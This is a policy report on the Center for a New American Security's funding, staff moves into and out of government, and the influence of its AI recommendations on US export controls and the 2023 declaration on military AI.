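# The influence of the Center for a New American Security's AI recommendations on US policy under Biden and Trump

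## What CNAS is and how its influence can be judged

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, DC, that works on national security and defence. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who have both held senior posts in Democratic administrations, founded it in 2007. It describes itself as bipartisan, and its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, once advised the Republican senator John McCain. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has 45 to 50 full-time employees and seven research programmes, four organised by subject and three by region. CNAS is small for an organisation so often mentioned in Washington. It took in about $14 million in 2024, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations reported revenue of $107 million in 2023.

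CNAS's work on AI runs across several of its seven programmes, as part of a multi-year initiative on the technology's risks and opportunities for national security. Some of it concerns the armed forces' own use of AI. Much of the rest concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the chips that make such models possible. These chips supply compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which is counted in operations, or single arithmetic steps. Governments are interested in compute because a frontier model needs a great deal of it, and because it comes from physical chips that officials can count and whose sale they can restrict. They usually restrict sales through export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. Janet Egan, who co-wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers,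 2025), studies how governments can use compute policy to manage the risks of advanced AI.

CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, and its publications carry the views of their authors alone. A "CNAS recommendation" is therefore, strictly, a recommendation by people who work there. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice. In March 2025 eight staff members signed a single response to the White House, under the centre's name, on what a national AI plan should contain. CNAS also claims credit as an institution when it raises money. On a fundraising page of August 2024, it said that it "punches well above its weight in policy impact" and outperforms its peers on "key metrics", without giving the metrics. Because these claims were made to prospective donors, evidence of the centre's influence should come from other sources.

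### Who pays for it

In the year to September 2024, CNAS had revenue of $14.06 million, 83.7% of it from contributions, and spent $13.80 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*. The filings do not name the contributors, but CNAS publishes a yearly list of donors grouped by the size of their contributions. The table shows some of the larger donors for the same year.

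| Kind of donor | $500,000 and above | $250,000 to $499,999 | $100,000 to $249,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | Northrop Grumman | | Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Leidos |
| Technology and chip companies | Amazon, Microsoft | Google | Meta, NVIDIA, Qualcomm |
| US government bodies | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | European Command's Russia Strategic Initiative | Office of Net Assessment (Pentagon) |
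| Foundations | Open Philanthropy, Carnegie Corporation, Smith Richardson | Roche Family Foundation | Jeffrey M. Talpins Foundation |

Critics have mostly looked at the first row. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that campaigns against what it sees as a militarised foreign policy, keeps a database of such gifts. The institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* ranks CNAS second among 50 think tanks, with at least $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, roughly a tenth of CNAS's revenue over those years. A later release, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, puts the 2024 figure at $1.42 million, again about a tenth.

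For AI policy, the second row probably matters more. Amazon (including its cloud subsidiary's separate gift), Microsoft, Google, Meta and NVIDIA together gave at least $1.55 million in the year to September 2024, based on the minimum of each gift's band. All five make or buy advanced AI chips and have a direct stake in how Washington regulates them.

CNAS also receives money specifically for AI work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, treats potential risks from advanced AI as one of its focus areas. *Center for a New American Security* (2022), a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance. Good Ventures also records a follow-up grant of $8,324,325 over three years, which InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a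 profile in a conservative-run database of advocacy groups, dates to 2025. Spread evenly, the second grant is worth about $2.8 million a year, or a fifth of what CNAS spent in 2024. No weapons maker's gift comes with a comparable published commitment to AI policy. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* (2024) describes a 24-month grant that, among other things, continues unofficial dialogues with Chinese and Russian experts on military AI.

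### Do the donors shape the recommendations?

The fullest version of the charge came in February 2021 from the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government appointments. Its press release, *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021), gives two main cases. In 2018 a CNAS report suggested that the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers, without disclosing that their manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, was among CNAS's largest donors. The critics put the value of the extra sales at $33 billion to $49 billion. In the other case, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the international rules on missile and drone exports. With the Emirati embassy's approval, CNAS then published some of the findings in a report that urged the first Trump administration to loosen its restrictions on drone exports. That report did not disclose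 the Emirati payment.

Neither case involved AI, but both show that CNAS failed to tell readers something they would have wanted to know. It is harder to say whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Brett Heinz, who co-wrote the critical report, left that question open in Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021), since companies may simply give to people who already agree with them. The Emirati case seems more troubling because the client paid for work on the very question at issue.

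Flournoy acknowledged in 2014 that "Every funder has intent" and said think tank managers must keep a funder's bias out of the analysis. A CNAS spokesman told Responsible Statecraft that the center takes no institutional positions and keeps rigorously to its policy on intellectual independence. Under that policy, CNAS accepts a gift only on the written condition that it retains full control over any content the gift pays for. It also names its donors every year, which many of its peers do not, and the Quincy Institute gives it four stars out of five for transparency.

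Editorial control does not settle which subjects get studied in the first place. Open Philanthropy, for instance, gave $101,187 for a working group on confidence-building measures for military AI, that is, steps such as notification, transparency or a shared code of conduct, meant to prevent unintended war. A funder can pay for a question like that and leave the answer entirely to the researchers, and the question will still have crowded out some other one. Donors' influence on CNAS's agenda is therefore close to certain. Their influence on its conclusions about AI is unproven, and there is at least one awkward fact for anyone who asserts it. Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, the response that the eight staff members signed, called for better export controls to keep leading AI chips from adversaries. NVIDIA, which sells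 such chips, was a six-figure donor. (One could reply that tighter controls suit a funder worried about advanced AI, and that this funder gives more.)

CNAS's influence is also harder to judge because its donors include large technology companies and defence contractors, which make their own case to officials. When the government did something that both a CNAS author and a donor wanted, the donor's own efforts could also explain the decision.

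### How a recommendation reaches officials

The most visible route is the published report, sometimes timed for when officials are looking for ideas. Fontaine and Flournoy (2025) wrote in *Investing in National Security*, a year-end letter to supporters, that CNAS had released *The First 100 Days* to guide the incoming administration. Formal comments are narrower. They answer a request for information, which an agency or the White House issues to seek public comment before it writes a policy. Anyone may respond, as CNAS did in March 2025. Congressional testimony puts a recommendation on the record in front of legislators, whether or not they asked for it.

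Other routes of influence leave much less of a public record. According to the Quincy Institute, think-tank scholars also advise Congress and the executive branch on pending bills, write questions for hearings and help to draft legislation, largely out of public view. This work does not necessarily contradict CNAS's statement that it does not lobby. For a tax-exempt charity, US law defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, which excludes advice to an executive agency about its own rules and some technical help that a congressional committee requests. CNAS also offers corporate partners private briefings with its experts: two a year at the $35,000 level, four at $65,000 and six at $125,000. Partners at the $125,000 level may also have the chance to nominate an executive to the advisory board, which has no governing power. The briefings let some companies hear from CNAS's experts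 and respond to them in private.

Finally, CNAS staff go into government and take their ideas with them. CNAS advertises this route, and the Pentagon's 2026 decision to limit its ties with the centre does not by itself close it. Appointments are easy to document, but it is usually harder to document what appointees argued for once in government.

The public record contains almost all of CNAS's reports and comments but very little of its private advice, so any assessment that relies on that record will tend to miss influence exerted in private.

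### Why a resemblance is not enough

If a policy closely resembles something a CNAS author wrote the year before, the author may have persuaded officials to adopt it. But officials may also have had the idea already and mentioned it to the author, or both may have taken it from a third party. A request for information makes influence even harder to judge, because the government indicates what it wants to hear and respondents have reason to write accordingly.

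Political scientists have struggled with this problem for decades. John Kingdon, who followed health and transport proposals through Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), concluded that tracing an idea to its origin leads to infinite regress, because there is always an earlier advocate. Donald Abelson, in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), compared American and Canadian institutes using counts such as media citations and appearances before legislators, but warned that these measure visibility, not influence. Kingdon's point suggests asking whether a particular recommendation can be connected to a particular provision, rather than who thought of it first. Four tests help establish such a connection.

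1. Did the recommendation come first? If officials had already announced or drafted the measure, the author was endorsing it.
2. How specific is the match? The March 2025 response contained 17 headline recommendations. One was to speed up the Defense Department's adoption of AI, which almost any administration would do anyway. Another was to build a system for removing censorship from Chinese open-source models, an idea unusual enough that its appearance in a later policy would mean something.
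3. Is there a documented link, such as a citation, an official's statement, or an author who moved into the office that wrote the policy?
4. Who else proposed the same thing? The more people were asking for it, the less any one of them can claim.

The evidence of influence falls into three grades. The strongest is a documented link, where a person, citation or official statement connects the recommendation to the policy. Next is a close match, where a specific recommendation came before a similar provision but no link between them is on record. The weakest is a common idea, where the recommendation resembles the policy but many others were also making it.

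An invented case shows how the grades work. In March a CNAS author proposes that cloud companies report to the Commerce Department, within 30 days, any foreign customer who rents more than 10,000 AI chips. In October the department issues a rule with the same deadline and threshold. This is a close match, because nobody else had proposed those numbers and the department does not explain where it got them. It becomes a documented link if the rule's published explanation cites the CNAS report, or if the report's author had joined the team that drafted the rule. It is a common idea if the rule only tells cloud companies to know who their foreign customers are, and two senators and half a dozen other think tanks had spent the year demanding that. The resemblance is not counted as evidence of influence if a draft of the rule had leaked in February, before the CNAS proposal.

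Even a documented link does not prove that the policy would have been different without CNAS. Officials may have cited a paper to support a decision they had already made, and an author who held the relevant office may have lost the argument there. Counting only the matches would also overstate CNAS's influence, because someone who makes 17 recommendations will see a few adopted by chance. The count should therefore include the recommendations that officials ignored or reversed.

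The policies to which these tests apply are, by date:

- October 2022 to January 2025: the Biden administration's export controls on AI chips
- February 2023: the US political declaration on military AI
- October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI
- July 2025: the Trump administration's AI Action Plan
- 2025 and 2026: the Trump administration's decisions on chip sales to China, and proposals to track exported chips

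## CNAS staff in government and the Pentagon's break with think tanks

If someone recommends a policy at CNAS and then joins the office that writes it, there is a documented link between the recommendation and the policy. People with CNAS ties joined both the Biden administration and the second Trump administration, but several took jobs unrelated to AI, and some of those in relevant posts had worked on other subjects at CNAS.

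### Biden's appointees

On 21 January 2021, the day after Joe Biden's inauguration, CNAS (2021) announced that nine of its experts and alumni, along with two board members, were joining his administration. Five of the eleven took posts that involved AI, chips or military technology.

| Person | Role at CNAS | Government post | Bearing on AI or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Kahl | Former head of the Middle East programme | Under secretary of defense for policy, 2021 to 2023 | Rules on autonomous weapons |
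| Ely Ratner | Executive vice president and director of studies | Special assistant to the secretary of defense, then assistant secretary for the Indo-Pacific, 2021 to 2025 | Military policy towards China |
| Susanna Blume | Director of the defence programme | Senior adviser in the Pentagon's cost-assessment office from January 2021, later its director | Spending on weapons and technology |
| Peter Harrell | Adjunct senior fellow | Senior director for international economics and competitiveness at the National Security Council (NSC), 2021 to 2022 | Economic competition, including chip supply |
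| Kurt Campbell | Co-founder and board member | Indo-Pacific coordinator at the NSC, 2021 to 2024, then deputy secretary of state until January 2025 | China policy as a whole |

Of the other six, Avril Haines became director of national intelligence and David Cohen deputy director of the CIA, where most work on AI would be secret. Victoria Nuland and Derek Chollet took diplomatic posts at the State Department, and Kayla Williams went to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Elizabeth Rosenberg is a borderline case. She had run CNAS's programme on energy, economics and security, and her reports on economic coercion dealt with subjects close to export controls. But she went to the Treasury, and the Commerce Department writes the rules on chip exports.

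Even for the five people in the table, work at CNAS was often only loosely related to the government post. Kahl's programme at CNAS dealt with the Middle East, but at the Pentagon he headed the office that produced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. His time at CNAS does little to explain the directive's contents.

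At CNAS, Blume led a series of 25 papers intended, according to CNAS, to inform the people who would draft the Pentagon's 2022 strategy, and she joined the Pentagon before they had finished it. However, her office dealt with costs and programmes, while Kahl's was responsible for the strategy. Ratner was lead author of a long CNAS study of Indo-Pacific strategy and went on to run Pentagon policy for the same region. His job closely matched the subject of the study, but AI was only one part of that subject.

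Harrell and Campbell held the posts closest to chip policy. Both were at the NSC in the period before the October 2022 export controls and had reason to take part in discussions about them. There is little public record of what either man argued.

The most important appointee for AI was Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and CNAS adjunct senior fellow. He joined the Pentagon in 2022, too late for the 2021 list, and helped write the 2023 declaration on military AI.

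### Trump's second term

Elbridge Colby directed CNAS's defence programme from 2018 to 2019. In April 2025 he became under secretary of defense for policy, Kahl's former post. He still held it in October 2026, when he approved cash bonuses for troops who improve the military's cyber operations (Harper, 2026, *Colby approves Pentagon policy for ‘cyber operations-peculiar’ monetary awards*).

Colby's post gives him a say in two of the subjects CNAS authors write about most, export controls and autonomous weapons. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Elbridge Colby*, a written questionnaire he completed before his confirmation, he listed the Pentagon's policies on export controls among the activities he would supervise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, makes the policy chief one of three officials who must approve certain autonomous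 weapons.

Colby's own views on AI are harder to find. The senators' questionnaire listed 14 technologies, among them "trusted AI and autonomy", and asked which would have the greatest military impact. Colby replied that he could not yet give a definitive assessment. He also declined to say whether the Pentagon was keeping pace with tools such as generative AI in information operations. These answers are weak evidence of his views, since he answered dozens of other questions the same way, as nominees tend to. He did tell the committee that he worried about the erosion of American technological advantages over China "more or less across the board".

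A better indication may come from the directive. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to limit them if the new text shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force. Colby now runs the office that produced the 2023 version, so he probably has a part in the update, but what he wants from it is not publicly known.

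Colby's chief of staff, Alexander Velez-Green, also worked at CNAS, as a research associate in the mid-2010s. His subjects included how emerging technologies affect strategic stability between the United States and Russia, according to a biography in Small Wars Journal. In an article from that time, which appears in Defense One's *Alexander Velez-Green*, he argued that militaries must leave the decision to go to war to humans, not autonomous weapons. He later advised the Republican senator Josh Hawley and worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

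Velez-Green ran the Pentagon's policy office from January 2025 until Colby arrived in April, and was then the principal drafter of the 2026 National Defense Strategy. His official biography, the Department of War's *Alexander Velez-Green*, credits him with several other strategy documents and does not mention AI. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He once wrote about autonomous weapons and now works beside the official who helps approve them, but his role in current AI policy, if any, is unknown.

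David Feith briefly held the most relevant job of all, senior director for technology and national security at the NSC, according to the 21st Century China Center's *David Feith*. The White House fired him in early April 2025, less than eleven weeks into the term. Fortune (2025) linked the dismissals of Feith and several colleagues to a meeting the day before between Trump and Laura Loomer, an activist who had questioned officials' loyalty. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post was less definite about the cause, and mentioned that several of those dismissed had heard there were problems with their vetting. What Feith did about AI or chips in those weeks is not publicly known. He has since joined the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Its profile of him, *David Feith*, also lists him as an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, so he may still have a formal tie to the centre.

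Alexandra Seymour, who had worked on AI and semiconductors as an associate fellow in CNAS's technology programme, reached the Trump administration through Congress. After CNAS, she led work for the Senate Commerce Committee on AI policy and on carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, according to INSA's *Alexandra Seymour*, a profile from an intelligence-industry association. She then directed the staff of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity before joining the White House's cyber office under Trump. Of the Trump appointees with CNAS ties, Seymour has the clearest record of work on AI policy, although she did that work in the Senate. She has since left government for a venture capital firm, according to Hudson Institute's *Alexandra Seymour*.

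None of these four went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department body that tests frontier models and replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. An appointment there would matter a good deal for CNAS's work on frontier AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader as of November 2026.

### From government back to CNAS

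People also move from government to CNAS. In May 2025 CNAS (2025) elected Campbell to its board again, four months after he left the State Department. At the same time it elected Anne Neuberger, who had been responsible for what CNAS calls "components of AI policy" as Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. Doug Beck, who led the Defense Innovation Unit from 2023 to 2025, has also returned to CNAS. The unit is the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, including AI and autonomous drones.

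These moves mean that ideas may flow from the government to CNAS as well as the other way. Neuberger helped run AI policy before she joined CNAS, so if CNAS authors later recommend something that resembles what she did in office, the government may have influenced the think tank. Former officials also know which proposals an agency could carry out and whom to call about them, which should make CNAS's advice more usable even when it is no more original. Campbell and Neuberger both served Biden, so their contacts are probably less useful while Trump is in office.

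### The Pentagon withdraws

In July 2025, days after pulling out of the Aspen Security Forum, a prestigious annual conference in Colorado, the Pentagon suspended its officials' participation in think-tank events. The press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, presented the policy partly as a way to save money. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* quotes her as promising "No more taxpayer-funded vacations to Aspen", although the ban apparently covered video calls too. Wilson also said the armed forces were getting back to defending the nation. Axios saw other motives: control of the message, politics, and distaste for the foreign-policy establishment.

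Price Floyd, a former head of public affairs at the Pentagon, replied that officials would hurt themselves by reducing the reach of their message. He also said that companies no longer knew which events to attend. Think tank researchers lose public events where they can question a general or an under secretary whom they would otherwise struggle to meet, and find out what officials think the department needs.

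By April 2026, the Pentagon had replaced the freeze with "thorough vetting" of each forum before officials could attend, and some senior officials had attended such events, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Pentagon had also restricted reporters' access and routed most of the military's contact with Congress through one office. Jewish Insider reported that senators of both parties complained that Colby's office did not communicate with them.

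Hegseth went further on 27 February 2026. In the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), he cancelled 93 fellowships at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. The fellowships send senior officers to a university or think tank for a year of professional education. Harvard lost the most, with 21. CNAS, Brookings, the Atlantic Council, New America and the Council on Foreign Relations each lost two, and CSIS lost four. Officers already in their fellowship year could finish it.

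Hegseth said he wanted an education focused on strategy and "grounded in realism", and that he would stop investing in institutions that failed to sharpen officers' skills or that undermined American values. According to NOTUS's *Hegseth’s Turn on Elite Universities Has Confused Service Members*, he also called the programmes "woke indoctrination". The memo contains no complaint specific to CNAS. It lists 21 possible replacements, including Hillsdale College, Liberty University and the University of Michigan, but no independent Washington think tank. One criterion for the new list is "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department", so an institution can lose its place because its staff criticise the Pentagon, however well they teach.

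Critics replied that the military would lose more than the institutions would. Carrie Lee, who used to teach in the military's senior colleges, told NOTUS that the department was cutting itself off from a major source of research just as it was "leaning into artificial intelligence". Lindsey Tepe of the American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, objected that the department was narrowing officers' choices and politicising their training. Lee's point is strong for Carnegie Mellon or MIT, where much of the technical work on AI takes place, but weaker for CNAS, which studies policy.

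CNAS lost only two visiting officers a year, but a colonel can tell researchers how a weapon programme works in practice and take their ideas back to a command. The loss matters mainly for military AI, because the White House and the Commerce Department make most of the decisions on frontier models and chips, and neither the event rules nor the memo applies to them. The administration also continued to employ people who had worked at CNAS, including Colby and Velez-Green, who were running Hegseth's policy office when he cancelled the two fellowships.

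Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said, "Think tanks, I hate to say it, we don't matter", comparing them with the press and Congress, whose job is oversight. A later defense secretary could restore the fellowships with another memo.

### Testing the revolving-door criticism

Critics of the "revolving door" argue that think tanks gain influence by supplying governments with staff. *Nonprofits in the Biden Administration* (2021), from Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors non-profits, made a fairly mild version of this argument. It said that administrations of both parties exchange staff with think tanks, and that this gives each side significant influence over the other. CNAS was one of several examples. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had ties to at least 60 people in the administration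 by one count, and Brookings had sent more than a dozen people from its foreign policy programme.

Eleven people is a large number for an organisation as small as CNAS, but only Ratner, Blume, Rosenberg and Williams were leaving full-time jobs there. The rest were alumni, adjunct fellows or board members, and several had ties to other institutions. Nuland and Haines had been fellows at Brookings, and Kahl had worked at the Penn Biden Center, which Biden had founded. That gave Biden a much more direct reason to trust Kahl than Kahl's connection to CNAS did. If Kahl brought a former employer's views to the Pentagon, there is no obvious reason to think they were CNAS's.

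With Trump's appointees, the order of events suggests that the government hired people whose views it already knew. Feith helped to make China policy more hawkish in the first Trump administration, as The Wire China (2026) recounts, and his bios show a career in journalism before that, with no think-tank post. Seymour had worked at Heritage and in the first Trump administration before she came to CNAS, according to CNAS's *Alexandra Seymour*. Colby led the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which put competition with China first, before he directed CNAS's defence programme. (He had been a fellow at CNAS earlier still, so the sequence is not perfectly clean.)

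Velez-Green started out at CNAS, but he seems to owe his present job to Colby. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Alexander Velez-Green*, he described more than a decade of work with Colby and said he had been the main adviser on the substance of Colby's book, *The Strategy of Denial*. Part of their early work together was on how emerging technologies affect stability with Russia, which was also his subject at CNAS. The centre may well have helped form that partnership. This is a kind of influence, but a weak one for this report's purposes, because we cannot infer from it what the two men would do about AI.

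CNAS researchers have spent years on confidence-building measures for military AI, which generally depend on rival armed forces being willing to talk. Colby, who used to work at CNAS, told the Senate that he was sceptical that relations between the American and Chinese militaries matter much, because the rivalry has geopolitical roots and civilians hold the top authority in both countries. He could hold that view and still support a specific agreement on AI, but it is not what one would expect if former staff carried CNAS's research agenda into government.

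Velez-Green had argued for human control over the decision to go to war, but the revision of the autonomous-weapons directive would be a poor test of whether he brought that view into policy. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, before he wrote, so keeping the phrase would not be evidence of his influence. Dropping it would be slightly more informative, because it would suggest that he had changed his mind, lost the argument or stayed out of it.

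Even when a government hires think tank staff because they already agree with it, the think tank's work can change the resulting policies. A president may choose people for their general outlook and leave them to settle the definitions, thresholds and exemptions, which often decide what a rule does. Someone who has spent three years on those details at a think tank arrives with answers ready. Think tanks also pay specialists to keep working on a problem while their party is out of power.

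To show that staff carried CNAS recommendations into government, one needs an appointee who wrote about a specific measure at CNAS and then worked on it in office. Horowitz fits because he wrote for CNAS about confidence-building measures for military AI before he joined the Pentagon and worked on the declaration. Kahl held a relevant office but had worked on a different subject at CNAS, and Feith held a relevant office only briefly. Harrell and Campbell had posts where they could influence chip policy, but that alone does not connect them to a particular CNAS recommendation.

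## The 2023 declaration on military AI

In February 2023 the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of practices for the military use of AI that it invited other countries to adopt. The declaration has no legal force. It covers uses of AI from weapons to payroll software, and about 58 countries had endorsed it by late November 2024. No other US policy on AI has a better-documented link to CNAS. The link is Michael Horowitz, who joined the Pentagon fifteen months after he co-wrote a CNAS report on the dangers of military AI.

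### What Horowitz and Scharre proposed

Horowitz wrote *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) with Paul Scharre, who then directed the think tank's technology programme. The paper called fears of an AI arms race overblown and concentrated on unintended wars. AI systems often fail in conditions they weren't trained for, and a military that fears falling behind may cut testing short to deploy them first. If its rivals do the same, they all end up with unreliable weapons. The paper called this a "race to the bottom" on safety.

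They also worried about encounters between such weapons. A human crew patrolling disputed waters can interpret an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous vessel follows its programming. If it opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether a government ordered the attack or a software error caused it. If the communications link is down, its commanders cannot call it back, even after a ceasefire.

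Horowitz and Scharre looked to the Cold War for remedies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to restrict dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and to consult regularly. This was a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because neither navy gave up any ships. Horowitz and Scharre set out the advantages and drawbacks of 13 possible confidence-building measures for AI.

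Some of the measures were very general, such as signing a code of conduct or a statement of principles, or stressing in public that military AI needs thorough testing. Others were much more concrete. An "autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how drones and uncrewed ships behave, for example that they never shoot first. Outsiders cannot inspect a drone's code, but they could tell whether a country was keeping to such a rule by watching what its drones do. Militaries could mark their vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. They could also keep autonomous systems out of agreed areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner's flight path, although the paper conceded that the riskiest places are usually in disputed territory.

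Two measures concerned nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers could promise that only humans would decide to launch, and they could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines.

### The two texts of the declaration

The State Department released the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), organised by the Netherlands and South Korea. The declaration contained 12 practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. The summit issued a separate, vaguer "call to action" that more than 50 states supported, including China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

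In November 2023 the United States issued a revised version with ten measures, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The table compares both versions with the main ideas in the CNAS report.

| Measure in the 2021 CNAS report | February 2023 text | November 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding statement by like-minded states | Yes, though only the United States had adopted it | Yes, with 32 endorsers at launch |
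| Public emphasis on testing | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about how militaries test AI | No, though states should publish general principles | In part: endorsers release "appropriate information" on how they apply the measures |
| International testing standards | No | No |
| Talks between rival militaries | No, only among endorsers | No, mainly among endorsers |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes, in broader terms | No |
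| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | No | No |
| Autonomous-incidents agreement | No | No |
| Marking of autonomous systems | No | No |
| Off-limits areas | No | No |

The declaration mostly includes ideas that a government can adopt alone or with friendly governments, and mostly omits those that need a rival's cooperation. For example, the United States might need rules with China to keep their drones from firing on each other, but it hardly needs such rules with Canada. An incidents agreement was also the more distinctive proposal. Many people wanted a statement of principles and better testing, so those ideas were not specific to the report, and their appearance in the declaration is fairly weak evidence of the report's influence.

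The November revision mostly moved the text further from the report. The February version called on states to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. The drafters removed "publish", along with a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both versions require that people can audit how a military builds its AI, but the November version limits auditing to the state's own defence personnel. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks 2023), a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, confirms that the drafters did not mean to give outsiders access. The limit is sensible for a military, but an audit that other countries never see does little to reassure them, which is the purpose of a confidence-building measure.

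One change in the November text went the other way by requiring training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. Horowitz and Scharre had warned about this bias among users of systems that look for signs of an enemy attack.

### The nuclear clause

The February text asked states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. This goes further than the CNAS proposal. Horowitz and Scharre wrote about the launch decision itself, and their measure would mainly have ruled out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The February clause also covers the information that reaches a president before the decision.

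The United States, Britain and France had already used its wording in a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Horowitz had been at the Pentagon for four months by then, but whether he worked on the joint paper is not publicly known.

The idea predated 2021. Horowitz and Scharre quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had rejected automated nuclear retaliation in 2019, when he was head of the Pentagon's AI centre. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, also recommended a public commitment that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The clause counts as a common idea on the three-grade scale for evidence of influence.

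The November version omitted the nuclear clause. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, noted the omission and urged the nuclear powers to make a separate commitment, which she thought "could be an easy win". It is unclear why the drafters cut the clause. Britain and France are unlikely to have objected, since they had already accepted the same wording. The drafters may have thought it out of place in a document meant for dozens of countries that have no nuclear weapons.

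### Where the other wording came from

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, nearly a year before the CNAS report. They require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, with a sentence or so explaining each. Seven of the 12 practices in the February 2023 declaration follow those explanations closely. The "governable" principle, for instance, includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and the same phrase appears in the declaration. Horowitz and Scharre reprinted the five principles in an appendix, so the report and the declaration share a lot of language that the Pentagon wrote.

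One of the other five practices is the nuclear clause. Another is oversight of high-consequence systems by senior officials, for which Steene and Jenks cite the reviews that the Pentagon already required under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. A third is legal review, which was also established American practice. Only the last two, publishing principles and continuing discussions, resemble something in the CNAS report and have no obvious source in the Pentagon's own rules. Both would also be expected in almost any diplomatic statement.

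NATO's October 2021 principles on military AI also had a small influence on the declaration's wording. In February the United States asked states to take "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, which is the Pentagon's phrase, but the November text uses NATO's phrase, "proactive steps". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the declaration as an international version of the Pentagon and NATO texts. This seems accurate as a description of the wording.

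Scharre, who co-wrote the report, had led the working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, published in 2012, while he was a Pentagon official. The declaration later drew on that policy. But Scharre had not yet joined CNAS when he worked on the directive, so this is evidence of what he achieved in government, not of the think tank's influence.

### Who wrote the declaration

The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile of Horowitz after his return to the university, states that he wrote the declaration. But in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), a public interview during his time at the Pentagon, Horowitz called it "really a collaboration" across the US government. In a joint commentary, Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who helped develop the text, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the Army, similarly attribute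 the declaration and its endorsements to a number of civilian and military staff at the Pentagon and the State Department, along with allies and partners.

The accounts may differ because a university has reason to be generous to its own professor, while a serving official has reason to share the credit. They do not really conflict, since one person can write a draft that many others then amend. Even on the account that gives him the least credit, Horowitz ran the Pentagon office for policy on emerging technologies and publicly explained the declaration on the department's behalf, which put him closer to policy on his own subject than most think-tank authors get.

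It is less clear whether Horowitz carried a CNAS *recommendation* into the Pentagon. He and Scharre had presented their measures as ideas for further research and not "to specifically advocate for any of these options". Taken literally, this means there was no recommendation to adopt. But two months later, in an online discussion published as CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz referred to "the recommendations we laid out" and said he was pleased that the National Security Commission on AI had taken up some of them, so the earlier disclaimer looks more like scholarly caution than neutrality.

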